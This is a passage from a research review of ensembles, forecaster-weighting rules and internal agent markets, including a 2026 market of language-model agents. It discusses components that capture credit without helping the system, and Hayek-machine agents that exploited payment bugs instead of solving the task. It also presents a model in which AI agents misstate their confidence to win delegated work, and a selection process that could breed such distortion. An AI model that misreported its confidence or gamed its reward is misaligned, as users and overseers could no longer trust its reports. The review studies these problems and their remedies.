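so with eight members and *β* at 0.9, none gets less than 1.25%. When the researchers switched to this loss after one pass through the data, the members' losses drew close together within about 20 steps. Used from the start, it raised average accuracy on new questions from 78.3% to 85.6%. They trained each version only once, but blending lowered the loss on new questions in all four language models they tested.

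This mechanism could also explain part of the ImageNet results, since those ensembles averaged probabilities too. Accuracy on new images alone is not enough to distinguish this mechanism from collusion. A high diversity score is not enough to diagnose collusion either, because members that have learned little can also produce one, as the very high diversity in the Qwen3-4B ensemble shows.

### The size of the members

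Joint training sometimes helps. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) trained 256 tiny networks, each with four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. Independent training gave an error rate of 16.3%. Blending joint and independent training, with *β* at 0.95, cut this to 10.3%, close to the 10.2% of a single large network with the same total number of parameters.

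The result reversed when the members were large. Four DenseNets on a harder image task had an error rate of 17.8% when trained independently and 22.1% when trained jointly. In the jointly trained ensemble, one member did well by itself while the others did badly. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data always finished ahead. Webb and colleagues averaged the networks' raw scores instead of their probabilities, which gives all members the same training signal. But that signal fades once one member fits the data, so the rest have little to learn from.

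*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split across nearly 600 ensembles. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, where discouraging it was often harmless. Large networks are usually right and confident. If every member already gives the correct answer a probability near 1, the members can disagree more only if some of them get worse.

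### Is this internal drift?

Offsetting shifts do not meet the definition of internal drift. Each member has a fixed vote and, with squared error, receives the same training signal as the others, so members do not compete for a larger share of either. Training also minimises the loss the developer specified. To the extent that the harm appears only on new data, it is a form of overfitting.

The shifts would matter more if a developer rewarded members according to their marginal contribution. In the example, removing either of the original members leaves the error unchanged, so each contributes zero. After the shifts, removing the member that predicts 1.2 raises the error by 0.60, and removing the other raises it by 1.40. Both now look valuable, although the ensemble is no better than before. If rewards depended on marginal contribution, offsetting shifts would be credit capture. Removal tests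 can therefore overrate members that offset each other, just as they underrate experts that duplicate each other.

The failure in Lin and colleagues' ensembles is closer to routing collapse. Members compete for weight on the training examples, and those that lead early get more of it. A member gains weight by giving the correct answer a higher probability, so the weight concentrates without credit capture. The ensemble's loss gets worse, but a different rule for dividing the weight restores it with the same members and data.

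### Successes and remedies

Özdogan and colleagues report a case in which a joint loss worked well. They trained a network to identify what a person was hearing or imagining from magnetic recordings of the brain. These recordings are noisy, so the system averages the network's scores over 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound or word. Training on the loss of that average was more accurate than every other method in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings per speech sound, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 56.5% for averaging the recordings first and 11.3% for training on single recordings and averaging the predictions later. In the seventh setting, imagined digits, training on single recordings and averaging later was more accurate, at 52.6% compared with 41.8% for the joint loss.

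This shows that a joint loss can generalise, but it is a weak test of the collusion theory. One shared network processes all the recordings, so it has no separate members that could acquire permanent offsets in opposite directions. Any constant shift in the network's output would affect every recording alike and not cancel out.

Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink (2026), in *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles*, trained ten decoders to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. For each message, only the decoder with the lowest loss learned from it. Every decoder became worse on its own, yet the ensemble tolerated about 0.66 decibels more noise than a single standard decoder at the same error rate. The decoders failed on different messages, and their errors couldn't cancel because the system picks one decoder's answer instead of averaging them. Their diversity was therefore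 real, which shows that poor individual performance doesn't prove collusion.

Recent ensembles that average their members' predictions mostly still include each member's own loss in training. *NeuroTrails* (2025) trains several branches of a network on the average of their individual losses and combines their predictions only afterwards. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) reports that training 10 or 20 overlapping networks on the ensemble's loss alone was slow and gave poor results, so its method adds individual losses.

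A more theoretical approach treats the ensemble as a distribution over all possible models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, prove that joint training is then a convex problem for common losses, so it has no inferior local solutions. They point out that convexity is lost when the ensemble has a fixed number of members, as every real ensemble does.

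*Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) offers another compromise between independent and joint training. It divides the training signal among members in proportion to each one's probability raised to a power *α* between 0 and 1. With *α* at 0.8, the member that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.001 would get about 0.4% of the signal instead of 0.1%. The blended loss with *β* at 0.9 would guarantee it at least 5% in an ensemble of two. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on the Llama model, however, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 85.3% and 85.6%. It is also unclear how much weight the individual losses should get, because the ranking of the blends changed with the measure of success and with when the researchers stopped training.

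## Do forecasters distort their predictions when accuracy earns influence?

When every ensemble member has a fixed weight, no member can gain influence by changing its predictions. Many systems instead give more weight to forecasters with good records. Forecasters who want influence then have a reason to report whatever prediction will increase their weight, which may differ from what they believe. Whether honest reporting is the best strategy depends on how the system measures errors and how it converts them into weight.

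### Weighting forecasters by their record

Researchers call the standard setting prediction with expert advice, though these experts have nothing to do with the subnetworks in a mixture of experts. In each round, several forecasters give a probability for an event, such as rain tomorrow. A combiner merges their forecasts, and those with more weight count for more. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives a loss *ℓ* between 0 and 1, and the combiner multiplies that forecaster's weight by

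$$1 - \eta\,\ell,$$

where *η* is the learning rate. A common variant multiplies by *e*<sup>−*ηℓ*</sup> instead. Both belong to a family called multiplicative weights.

Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, one gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2, and it rains. Their losses, measured by squared error, are 0.01 and 0.64. At a learning rate of 0.5, their weights are multiplied by 0.995 and 0.68, so the first forecaster now has 59% of the total weight.

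The usual measure of success is *regret*, the combiner's total loss minus that of the single best forecaster, identified in hindsight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the standard guarantee for a combiner that chooses at random in proportion to weight. If *M* is its expected total loss, *m<sub>i</sub>* the total loss of forecaster *i*, and *K* the number of forecasters, then for every forecaster

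$$M \le (1+\eta)\,m_i + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

If the best of ten forecasters loses 2,000 points over 10,000 rounds and the learning rate is 0.03, the regret is at most 137 points, or 0.014 per round. With a lower learning rate and a longer run, the regret per round approaches zero. Algorithms with this property are called "no-regret".

The guarantee holds whatever the forecasters report, but it compares the combiner only with those reports. If the best-informed forecaster distorts every forecast, the combiner can have no regret and still do much worse than it would have with that forecaster's real beliefs.

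### Which errors to count

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.6. The table shows the loss this forecaster expects from an honest report and from an exaggerated one.

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For a belief *b* and a report *p*, the expected absolute loss is *b* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*. This is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly 0.5. The expected squared loss is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)², which is lowest when the report equals the belief. Squared loss, unlike absolute loss, is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

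The mistake of scoring forecasters by absolute loss has also been made in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, was then rating pollsters mainly by absolute loss, and a low rating could cost a pollster business. They give no evidence that pollsters distorted their results in response. They do cite weather forecasters who reported a 5% chance of rain as 25%, but those forecasters did so because people dislike unexpected rain, not to gain influence.

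Exaggeration can harm the combined forecast even though it lowers the forecaster's own expected loss. In one of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's examples, two equally weighted forecasters believe that an event has probabilities of 0.49 and 1. The average of their beliefs, 0.745, clearly favours the event. Under absolute loss they report 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, a tie. The first forecaster is following the scoring rule, because reporting 0 gives a lower expected loss than reporting 0.49. But the rule rewards individual accuracy, while a good combined forecast also depends on how confident each forecaster is. Selecting the most productive hens failed in a similar way, because it ignored their effects on the rest of the flock.

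### The price of selfish forecasters

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a rule for multiplying weights makes honest reporting forecasters' best strategy exactly when it is a proper scoring rule. This holds even if forecasters coordinate their reports to raise their total weight. The standard update meets this condition for squared loss, but for absolute loss the designer has to update the weights using a different measure from the one that defines success, which has a drawback.

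The next table gives worst-case ratios, over long runs, of the combiner's absolute loss to the loss that the best forecaster's true beliefs would have incurred.

| Combiner | Honest forecasters | Forecasters that seek weight |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with more weight behind it | 2 | At least 4 with the standard update; between 2.2 and 3.41 with a truthful one |
| May choose at random | 1 | At most 2.62 with a truthful update |

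The figure of 4 comes from a construction in which one forecaster always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the combiner picks. The combiner therefore loses 1 point in every round. In each round, the forecaster who is right is certain and has a true loss of 0, while the one who is wrong is privately almost undecided and has a true loss of about 0.5. Their true losses add up to about half a point per round, so the better forecaster loses at most about a quarter of a point per round on average.

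Truthful updates avoid this problem but create another. To get an undecided forecaster to report 0.5, the update must reward that report more than a blind guess of 0 or 1. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 therefore ends up with more weight than one who alternates between being completely right and completely wrong, although both average an absolute loss of 0.5. If the first forecaster then starts making confident mistakes, the combiner relies on it for too long. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use this to prove that no truthful update can guarantee vanishing regret under absolute loss, and they extend the result to untruthful updates under mild technical conditions.

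Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also simulated ten forecasters who drifted in and out of being well informed. After 200,000 rounds, the loss with truthful updates was about 1.003 times that of the best forecaster, compared with 1.14 times with the standard update. This meets two of the checks for internal drift, since the objective suffered against a fair baseline and a different allocation rule restored it. But the researchers programmed the simulated forecasters to round their reports to 0 or 1, so the experiment measures the damage from misreporting and doesn't show how often real forecasters misreport.

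### Influence is relative

In this model, forecasters care about their raw weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that a forecaster's influence depends on their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence. Forecasters who want a larger share can gain by misreporting, even under squared loss.

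Suppose ten forecasters have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. Nine of them say 0, and the tenth believes the chance of rain is 0.5. If it rains, the other nine lose half their weight, so the tenth's remaining weight makes up a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore gains more from doing well when it rains than when it stays dry. It maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.62 instead of 0.5, which raises that share from 12.57% to 12.66% but also raises its expected squared loss from 0.250 to 0.264. This is a small but clear case of credit capture, because the forecaster gains influence by making a worse forecast.

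The exponential variant creates a further incentive to exaggerate. For example, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is the exponential update with a learning rate of 1 and logarithmic loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted forecasters say 0.5, and the last believes the chance of rain is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives the last forecaster an expected share of 1.04%, while reporting 1 gives 1.19%. The loss from a confident mistake is unlimited, but a weight can't fall below zero, so the penalty is too small to deter the gamble.

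Freeman and colleagues' remedy treats weight as money. In each round, every forecaster bets a fraction *η* of its share against the others. If *π<sub>i</sub>* is forecaster *i*'s share and *ℓ̄* is the average loss weighted by share, the new share is

$$\pi_i\left(1 - \eta(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right).$$

The new shares add up to 1 without any division, and each share falls linearly as that forecaster's loss rises. A forecaster therefore maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss, which under a proper scoring rule it does by reporting honestly. In the ten-forecaster example, reporting 0.5 now gives an expected share of 11.13%, and reporting 0.62 gives 11.06%. Regret over *T* rounds is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*), a bound that grows no faster than the one for the standard updates.

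Freeman and colleagues tested how much performance their truthful method loses in practice, using forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–2019 season, 302 forecast all 267 games. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from those 302 and ran each algorithm on the same forecasts. Their method had almost the same regret as the standard update with 1 − *ηℓ*, but both did worse than the exponential variant, which is especially suited to squared loss.

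This shows that a truthful rule need not be much less accurate. The comparison did not test whether the rule makes people more honest, because every algorithm received forecasts that people had already submitted. Those people were competing for places on a public leaderboard, so their forecasts may not have matched their beliefs.

### Looking further ahead

A forecaster who reports a probability of 1 and is wrong loses all their weight under Bayes' rule. That gamble might suit someone who cares only about the next round, but not someone who wants influence for years. Freeman and colleagues proved their main guarantees only for short-sighted forecasters. They also proposed an algorithm that is truthful for forecasters who plan ahead, but could not prove that its regret vanishes.

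In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) showed that, under squared loss, the standard exponential update already gives forecasters an incentive to report close to what they believe. If the learning rate *η* is below 0.25, a forecaster whose report is more than 4*η* from their belief could improve their chance of selection by reporting closer to it, whatever the others do. At a learning rate of 0.01, a sensible forecaster therefore reports within 0.04 of their belief. The result covers forecasters who care about any mixture of future rounds, provided they regard the events as independent. It also yields vanishing regret measured against forecasters' beliefs, not just their reports.

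The actual distortion can be much smaller than this limit. If one forecaster among many believes an event has a probability of 0.6, and the others' total weight doesn't depend on the outcome, the report that maximizes its expected weight is about 0.68 at a learning rate of 1, but only 0.605 at a rate of 0.1. A low learning rate reduces the distortion because each forecast changes the weights only slightly, and the exponential curve is almost straight over small changes.

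Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) later achieved exact truthfulness with vanishing regret in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each round, their mechanism holds a new lottery for every past event. Each lottery picks one forecaster at random and gives that forecaster a penalty point with a probability of 50% plus a quarter of their loss on that event. The forecaster with the fewest points makes the next forecast. Honesty minimizes a forecaster's chance of a penalty in every lottery, so it is the best strategy for any future round.

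This makes learning slower when there are many forecasters. Regret now grows roughly with √(*TN*) for *N* forecasters, instead of √(*T* ln *N*). With 100 forecasters, the factor that depends on *N* rises from about 2 to 10. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that exact truthfulness makes this slowdown unavoidable, but they have not proved it.

When the combiner can consult only one forecaster per round, Freeman and colleagues' truthful algorithm has a regret bound that grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, whereas algorithms for honest forecasters achieve √*T*. Over a million rounds, the first quantity is ten times the second. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) proved that the algorithm's regret does grow that fast in the worst case. Soon afterwards, *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) showed that a small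 correction to the algorithm's loss estimates removes most of the gap, so keeping short-sighted forecasters honest adds almost no regret. For forecasters who plan ahead, the best known truthful method still has regret that grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

### Winner takes all

Distortion is worse when only the top forecaster gains anything. Frongillo and colleagues describe three people who give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. The first is by far the best forecaster but can't win, because one of the others will always be closer to the outcome. The first forecaster would win half the time by saying 1 instead. Scoring by squared loss doesn't prevent this, because a contestant who needs the best score gains from taking risks, even when doing so worsens their average score.

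The winner of the data-science platform Kaggle's 2017 competition to predict college basketball results adjusted his forecasts to improve his chances. He simulated the tournament and his rivals' entries 10,000 times. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) quotes an interview in which he estimated a 15% chance of finishing in the top five with his honest probabilities and a 25% chance with the adjusted submission. The adjusted submission used two entries, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

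Contest organizers can remove the incentive to distort forecasts by awarding a point for each event through a lottery, in which better forecasts have better odds, and choosing whoever has the most points. But luck then plays a larger part, so finding a good forecaster takes more events. Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights need far fewer events than the lottery, and conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of events needed by at most a constant factor.

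Those constants are large. The Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. According to Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, if everyone is honest and the top score wins, about 1,800 events are enough to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. The figure is about 196,000 for multiplicative weights and 2.3 million for the lottery. Far fewer events may be enough in practice, but neither of the two methods that discourage distortion is guaranteed to pick a good winner in a contest of that size.

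*WOMAC* (2025) attributes the bad incentives to scoring forecasts against single, noisy outcomes. If organizers could score against the true probability, the forecaster who said 0.5 in the example above would win with that forecast. Organizers don't know the true probability, so the proposed contest estimates it from the forecasters' predictions.

### A forecaster that wants the system to fail

Some participants might seek influence to misuse it. In *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) studied a combiner with two forecasters. One is honest and right with probability *μ*. The other knows every outcome in advance and tries to maximize the combiner's loss.

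If the malicious forecaster always lies, it soon loses its weight, and the combiner's average loss settles at 1 − *μ*, the same as the honest forecaster's. It can do more damage by lying only when its weight is high enough. Suppose *μ* is 0.9, both forecasters start with half the weight, and each mistake halves a forecaster's weight before the combiner rescales the weights to sum to 1. The malicious forecaster lies when it has half the weight, which drops its weight to a third. It then tells the truth until a mistake by the honest forecaster brings the two back to equal weight, and then it lies again. This strategy raises the combiner's average loss from 0.100 to 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise it above 1 − *μ*², which is 0.19 here.

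The malicious forecaster earns credit in some rounds and uses it in others, much as an overgeneral rule in a classifier system earns credit in one state and takes control in another. The attack depends on a fixed learning rate, which lets a few good forecasts restore lost weight at any time. When the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the round number, the combiner's average loss returns to 0.100 in the long run. In other settings, the falling rate is a drawback because the combiner takes longer to adjust when an honest forecaster gets better or worse.

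### Who actually seeks weight?

All these results assume forecasters who choose their reports to gain weight or, in the malicious case, to do harm. Ordinary ensemble members do neither, because a developer fits each one to data and the weight it later receives normally has no effect on its training. For example, a combiner's use of absolute loss will not make a network trained on squared loss start outputting 1.

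The assumption fits people in forecasting contests much better, and it may also fit pollsters whose ratings affect their income. Freeman and colleagues mention the Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting contest. The project scored its own forecasters and gave the top 2% perks such as paid conference travel. Some of them later worked for a company that grew out of the project.

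AI agents could also fit the assumption if they respond to how a system uses their reports. *The Confidence Game* (2026) presents a two-period model in which an agent tells a user how confident it is before the user decides whether to delegate a task to it. Admitting that a task is hard lowers the user's opinion of the agent's ability. Fully truthful reporting is not an equilibrium in either period, so an agent that wants work has a reason to misstate its confidence. This mathematical result assumes a strategic agent, and a given language model may not behave like one.

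Selection could produce the same behaviour even if no agent acts strategically. Suppose a developer repeatedly copies the language-model agents with the most weight, makes small changes to the copies' prompts and discards the other agents. If absolute loss sets the weights, variants that round 0.6 up to 1 will on average be copied more often, just as programs that happened to look slow survived Ofria's test. The developer could check for this by evolving two populations on the same questions, weighting one by absolute loss and the other by squared loss with a low learning rate. If forecasts drift towards 0 and 1 only in the first population, the weighting rule is the cause.

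## Can an internal market make self-interested components serve the whole?

A combiner can score each forecast once the outcome is available, but many tasks provide no such check on individual steps. A system that solves a long puzzle may receive its only reward at the end, after hundreds of components have acted. An internal market addresses this by letting components buy and sell the right to act. A component that improves the state of the task can sell that right to the next component for more than it paid.

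Holland's bucket brigade already passed rewards back through payments of this kind, but rules could still profit without helping the whole system. Later designs tried to prevent that.

### The Hayek machine

The Hayek machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. Baum (1996) introduced the first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, and Baum and Durdanovic (2000) describe a later one in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*.

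The components, called agents, are small programs, each with its own money. The machine holds an auction before every turn. Each agent simulates what it would do, estimates the value of the resulting state and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and acts on the task. It then collects any reward, along with the next winner's bid.

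An agent that grows rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy starting money and later takes a share of the copy's profits, typically a tenth. The machine removes an agent whose wealth falls below its starting sum. Agents also pay a very small tax on the computation they use.

Trades must meet three conditions: everything has an owner, every sale is voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. One agent at a time owns the whole task, and only that agent can act on it, sell it or collect the reward. The owner can refuse a low offer by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In Holland's system, by contrast, many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active at the right moment even if its action does harm.

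Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents had to copy the colour sequence of the first stack onto the second, using the other two stacks for storage, and earned a reward only for a complete copy. In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of problems with a target stack of 200 blocks, often with hundreds of agents acting in sequence.

These agents had a built-in instruction that counted correctly placed blocks. Without it, the machine could handle targets of about 50 blocks. A neural network that was given the count too handled at most 8, and genetic programming handled only 4 or 5.

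### Breaking the rules

When agents in Baum and Durdanovic's machine had a way to create money, either by design or because of a bug, the agents learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When the tax was too high, money drained away until only essentially random agents remained.

To weaken ownership, the researchers chose each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid. An owner that bid 10 to keep the task would lose it a third of the time to a rival that bid 5. With everything else unchanged, the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks, even when agents could count the correct blocks.

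This is good evidence that the rules matter, since the task and the reward stayed the same. The ownership result is the clearest, because the researchers describe the effects of creating and losing money only in general terms. The bugs show that protecting the accounts takes more than limiting what agents can do. Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko's code because its rules could rewrite it. The Hayek agents had no instructions for editing the accounts, but they could profit from errors in the code that handled payments.

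### Difficulty reproducing the results

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt Hayek4, a later version of Hayek. The original Hayek4 had evolved five rules that could solve the block puzzle at any size. When they installed those rules by hand, the rebuilt machine reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When it had to discover the rules itself, it typically reached 5 blocks and then stopped improving. They concluded that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art".

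New agents were probably part of the problem. Each one entered with a bid just above the highest existing one, so it always won its first auction and could interrupt a working sequence. Progress slowed greatly when the researchers let the five good rules produce new agents, even with mutation switched off.

Baum and Durdanovic had also found that new agents often caused failures. Their main performance measure excluded problems on which new agents had just entered, because a user could stop creating agents after training. That is reasonable for judging the finished system, but it omits failures that new agents caused during training.

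The rebuilt machine's failure suggests that sound market rules are not enough to make a system learn reliably. It doesn't refute the earlier results, because the rebuilt machine differed from the original in several ways, including a fixed reward and a different method of adjusting bids.

### An agent that does nothing

Suppose agent A pays the system 3 for the first turn, improves the task and sells it to agent B for 6. B finishes the task and collects a reward of 10. Now suppose agent M buys the task from A for 5.5, does nothing and sells it to B for 6.

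| Agent | Profit without M | Profit with M |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 |
| M | – | 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 |
| B | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The profits add up to 7 in both cases, so M has created no money. Its marginal contribution is zero, but it has taken 0.5 that A would otherwise have earned. This is small-scale credit capture, and it happens without forged accounts or loss-making trades.

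M profits because A mistakenly sold for 5.5 what B would have bought for 6. In an open auction, M would have to bid more than 6 to beat B and would then resell at a loss. M can profit only if B misses that auction and A sells at once instead of waiting. B might miss it if, for instance, a random selection of agents bids each time. Baum and Durdanovic argue that newcomers can profit only by increasing the total reward, but their argument assumes that owners hold out for the best price.

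Competition shrinks M's profit even when B is absent. If a second idle agent offers 5.7 and a third offers 5.9, the winner earns only 0.1, and A gets almost the full price. But the useless step remains, because the winner still makes a small profit.

Charging every agent a fixed rent for each task can remove an idle agent. A rent of 0.2 would bankrupt one that earns 0.1, while leaving A and B well in profit. Without competition, the rent would have to exceed 0.5 to remove M. A rent that high can also remove useful agents that seldom act. For example, an agent that earns 4 on every tenth task averages 0.4 per task, so a rent of 0.6 would bankrupt it.

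Kwee and colleagues ran a machine that learned to find food in a small maze using one bit of memory. All the bids settled at 100, the size of the reward, so each agent paid as much as it received. One route included a needless step. An agent set the memory to 1, another moved north, and a third set the memory back to 0.

The first agent did contribute, because the rule for moving north applied only when the memory was 1. A more general rule would have made both memory changes unnecessary on that route, but the extra steps carried almost no penalty, so selection did little to favour such a rule.

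### Paying for marginal contribution

The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a more direct solution, now known as difference rewards, which pays each component its marginal contribution. If *G* is the score on the external objective, *z* is what all the components do, and *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the same without component *i*, the reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

In the example, the task earns 10 with all components present and nothing without A or without B, so A and B each receive 10. Removing M changes nothing, so M receives 0, even without rent or rivals. The second term does not depend on what component *i* does, so if the other components do not change, *i* can raise its own reward only by raising the score of the whole system.

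The market pays A and B for the value each adds in turn. A raises the price of the task from 3 to 6, and B turns a task worth 6 into a reward of 10. Difference rewards total 20, twice what the task earned, so they can't serve as money in a system that has to balance its accounts.

They also require an estimate of what would have happened without each component. For 1,000 agents, that could mean running the task up to 1,000 more times. Duplicates are also a problem, since two identical copies of B would each receive nothing.

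Difference rewards don't prevent two components from gaining together, either. If two ensemble members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel out, both can raise their marginal contributions without improving the ensemble. The reward only discourages a member from shifting alone. If both members predict 0.2 for a target of 0, for example, one that shifts up by 1 by itself would get a reward of −0.45.

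### Second-price auctions

In the Hayek machine, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that values a task at 8 therefore has an incentive to bid only slightly more than its highest-bidding rival, which requires guessing that rival's bid.

In a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so agents don't need to guess what their rivals will bid. If the best rival bids 6, an agent that values the task at 8 pays 6 and gains 2 with any bid above 6. Bidding less than 8 risks missing a profitable purchase, and bidding more risks paying more than the task is worth. The agent's best strategy is therefore to bid its true value, just as honest reporting is the best strategy under a proper scoring rule.

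If both bids are honest, the winner's profit of 2 is also its marginal contribution, because without it the system would have used an agent worth 6.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, applied this auction to tasks with many steps. The profit of the winner at step *t*, agent *i*, is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_k b_{t+1}^k - \max_{j \ne i} b_t^j,$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is any immediate reward and the *b* terms are bids. The discount factor *γ*, at most 1, reduces the value of later income. The first two terms are what the agent earns, and the last is the second-highest bid, which it pays.

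The value of winning depends on how others will bid at the next step, so honest bidding is no longer always the best strategy. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding by everyone is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bids while the others bid honestly.

### Why duplicates help

A second-price auction can create money when agents trade with each other. If the two highest bids at the next step are 8 and 6, the formula credits the seller with 8 while the buyer pays only 6. The buyer could bid 80 and still pay 6, which would make the previous step look worth 80. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

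Their solution, the cloned Vickrey society, has at least two agents for every possible action. Identical agents value a task equally, so if both bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same. In the example, both would bid 8, the buyer would pay 8, and the seller would receive 8.

Clones are also meant to prevent bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither would gain by changing its bid, so the worse agent stays in control.

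Adding clones does not by itself rule this out, because one agent could still bid 100 while all the others bid 0. In the main experiments, however, each pair of clones shared one bidding network, so if it learned to bid around 100, both clones would bid that much and the winner would have to pay around 100. Clones with separate networks performed about as well.

The researchers tested the design in a simulated corridor with a reward only at the right-hand end. Without clones, none of the three payment methods they tried led to the best route. With clones, learning was fastest when the seller received exactly what the buyer paid, which was the second-highest bid.

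One version had clones but still credited the seller with the highest bid. Because the clones' bids varied randomly, this could create money. A bubble formed in which the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. This result comes from a very different kind of learner and supports Baum and Durdanovic's finding about conserving money, though only in small simulations.

The proof assumes that each agent maximizes its own profit and knows what winning is worth. It shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not show that learning agents will find it. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its bids alone, but several might gain by changing theirs together, so the proof does not rule out collusion.

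### A market of language-model agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents in a population use the same unchanged model but have different prompts. Each agent uses one part of its prompt to decide whether to bid in the current situation and another to decide how to act. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, and the last agent to act collects the reward.

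The first time a new agent qualifies for an auction, the system permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the agent wins at least once and is tested. If it earns less than it bids, it loses money each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. If it earns more, it may grow rich enough to produce offspring. These enter with slightly higher bids and take over its work, so prices can rise even though each agent's bid is fixed.

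The researchers report that frozen bids worked better than bids chosen by the language model, bids proportional to wealth or a single bid for every component. They note that this fits Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles.

Agents pay rent periodically, and those that run out of money leave the population. Some replacements are variations on the richest agent, and others are corrected versions of failed ones. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' wealth and runs the task again, up to a set number of times. This stops a disruptive newcomer from ruining the others, but it requires extra computation.

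### How well did it work?

In the main mathematics experiment, the population started with agents that planned the next step, carried it out or checked it. They used Llama 3.1, a small language model, and could write only short passages, so none could solve a whole problem alone. They trained on 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy on test problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with a published figure of 51.9% for a single agent that could write full solutions.

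The average result was much lower. The table also shows what happened when the researchers changed the rent or the reward.

| Mathematics | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single complete agent | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Market, original settings | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Rent ten times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| Rewards one-fifth as large | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Rewards four times larger | 40.9% | 47.0% |

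The market clearly improved a weak group of agents, but on average it did worse than the single agent. Qi and colleagues don't say whether this average covers separate runs or different points during training. Either way, comparing the best of several results with a single published figure favours the market.

The single agent also had no chance to improve its prompt on the 100 training problems. The researchers still plan to compare the approaches with equal computing budgets, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. Until then, it is unclear whether a market uses computing power better than a single agent does.

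In financial research, where each agent could use only one tool, the market's mean score was higher than the single agent's score. The researchers also removed parts of the system in this setting.

| Financial research | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations on rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
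| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The test had only 20 tasks, each worth 5 percentage points, and removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, less than one task. Stopping either method of creating agents lowered it far more. These results suggest that much of the gain came from improving prompts by trial and error, which an evolutionary system can do even if it has no market. No version kept the auction but removed the payments between agents, so the experiment can't show how much those payments helped.

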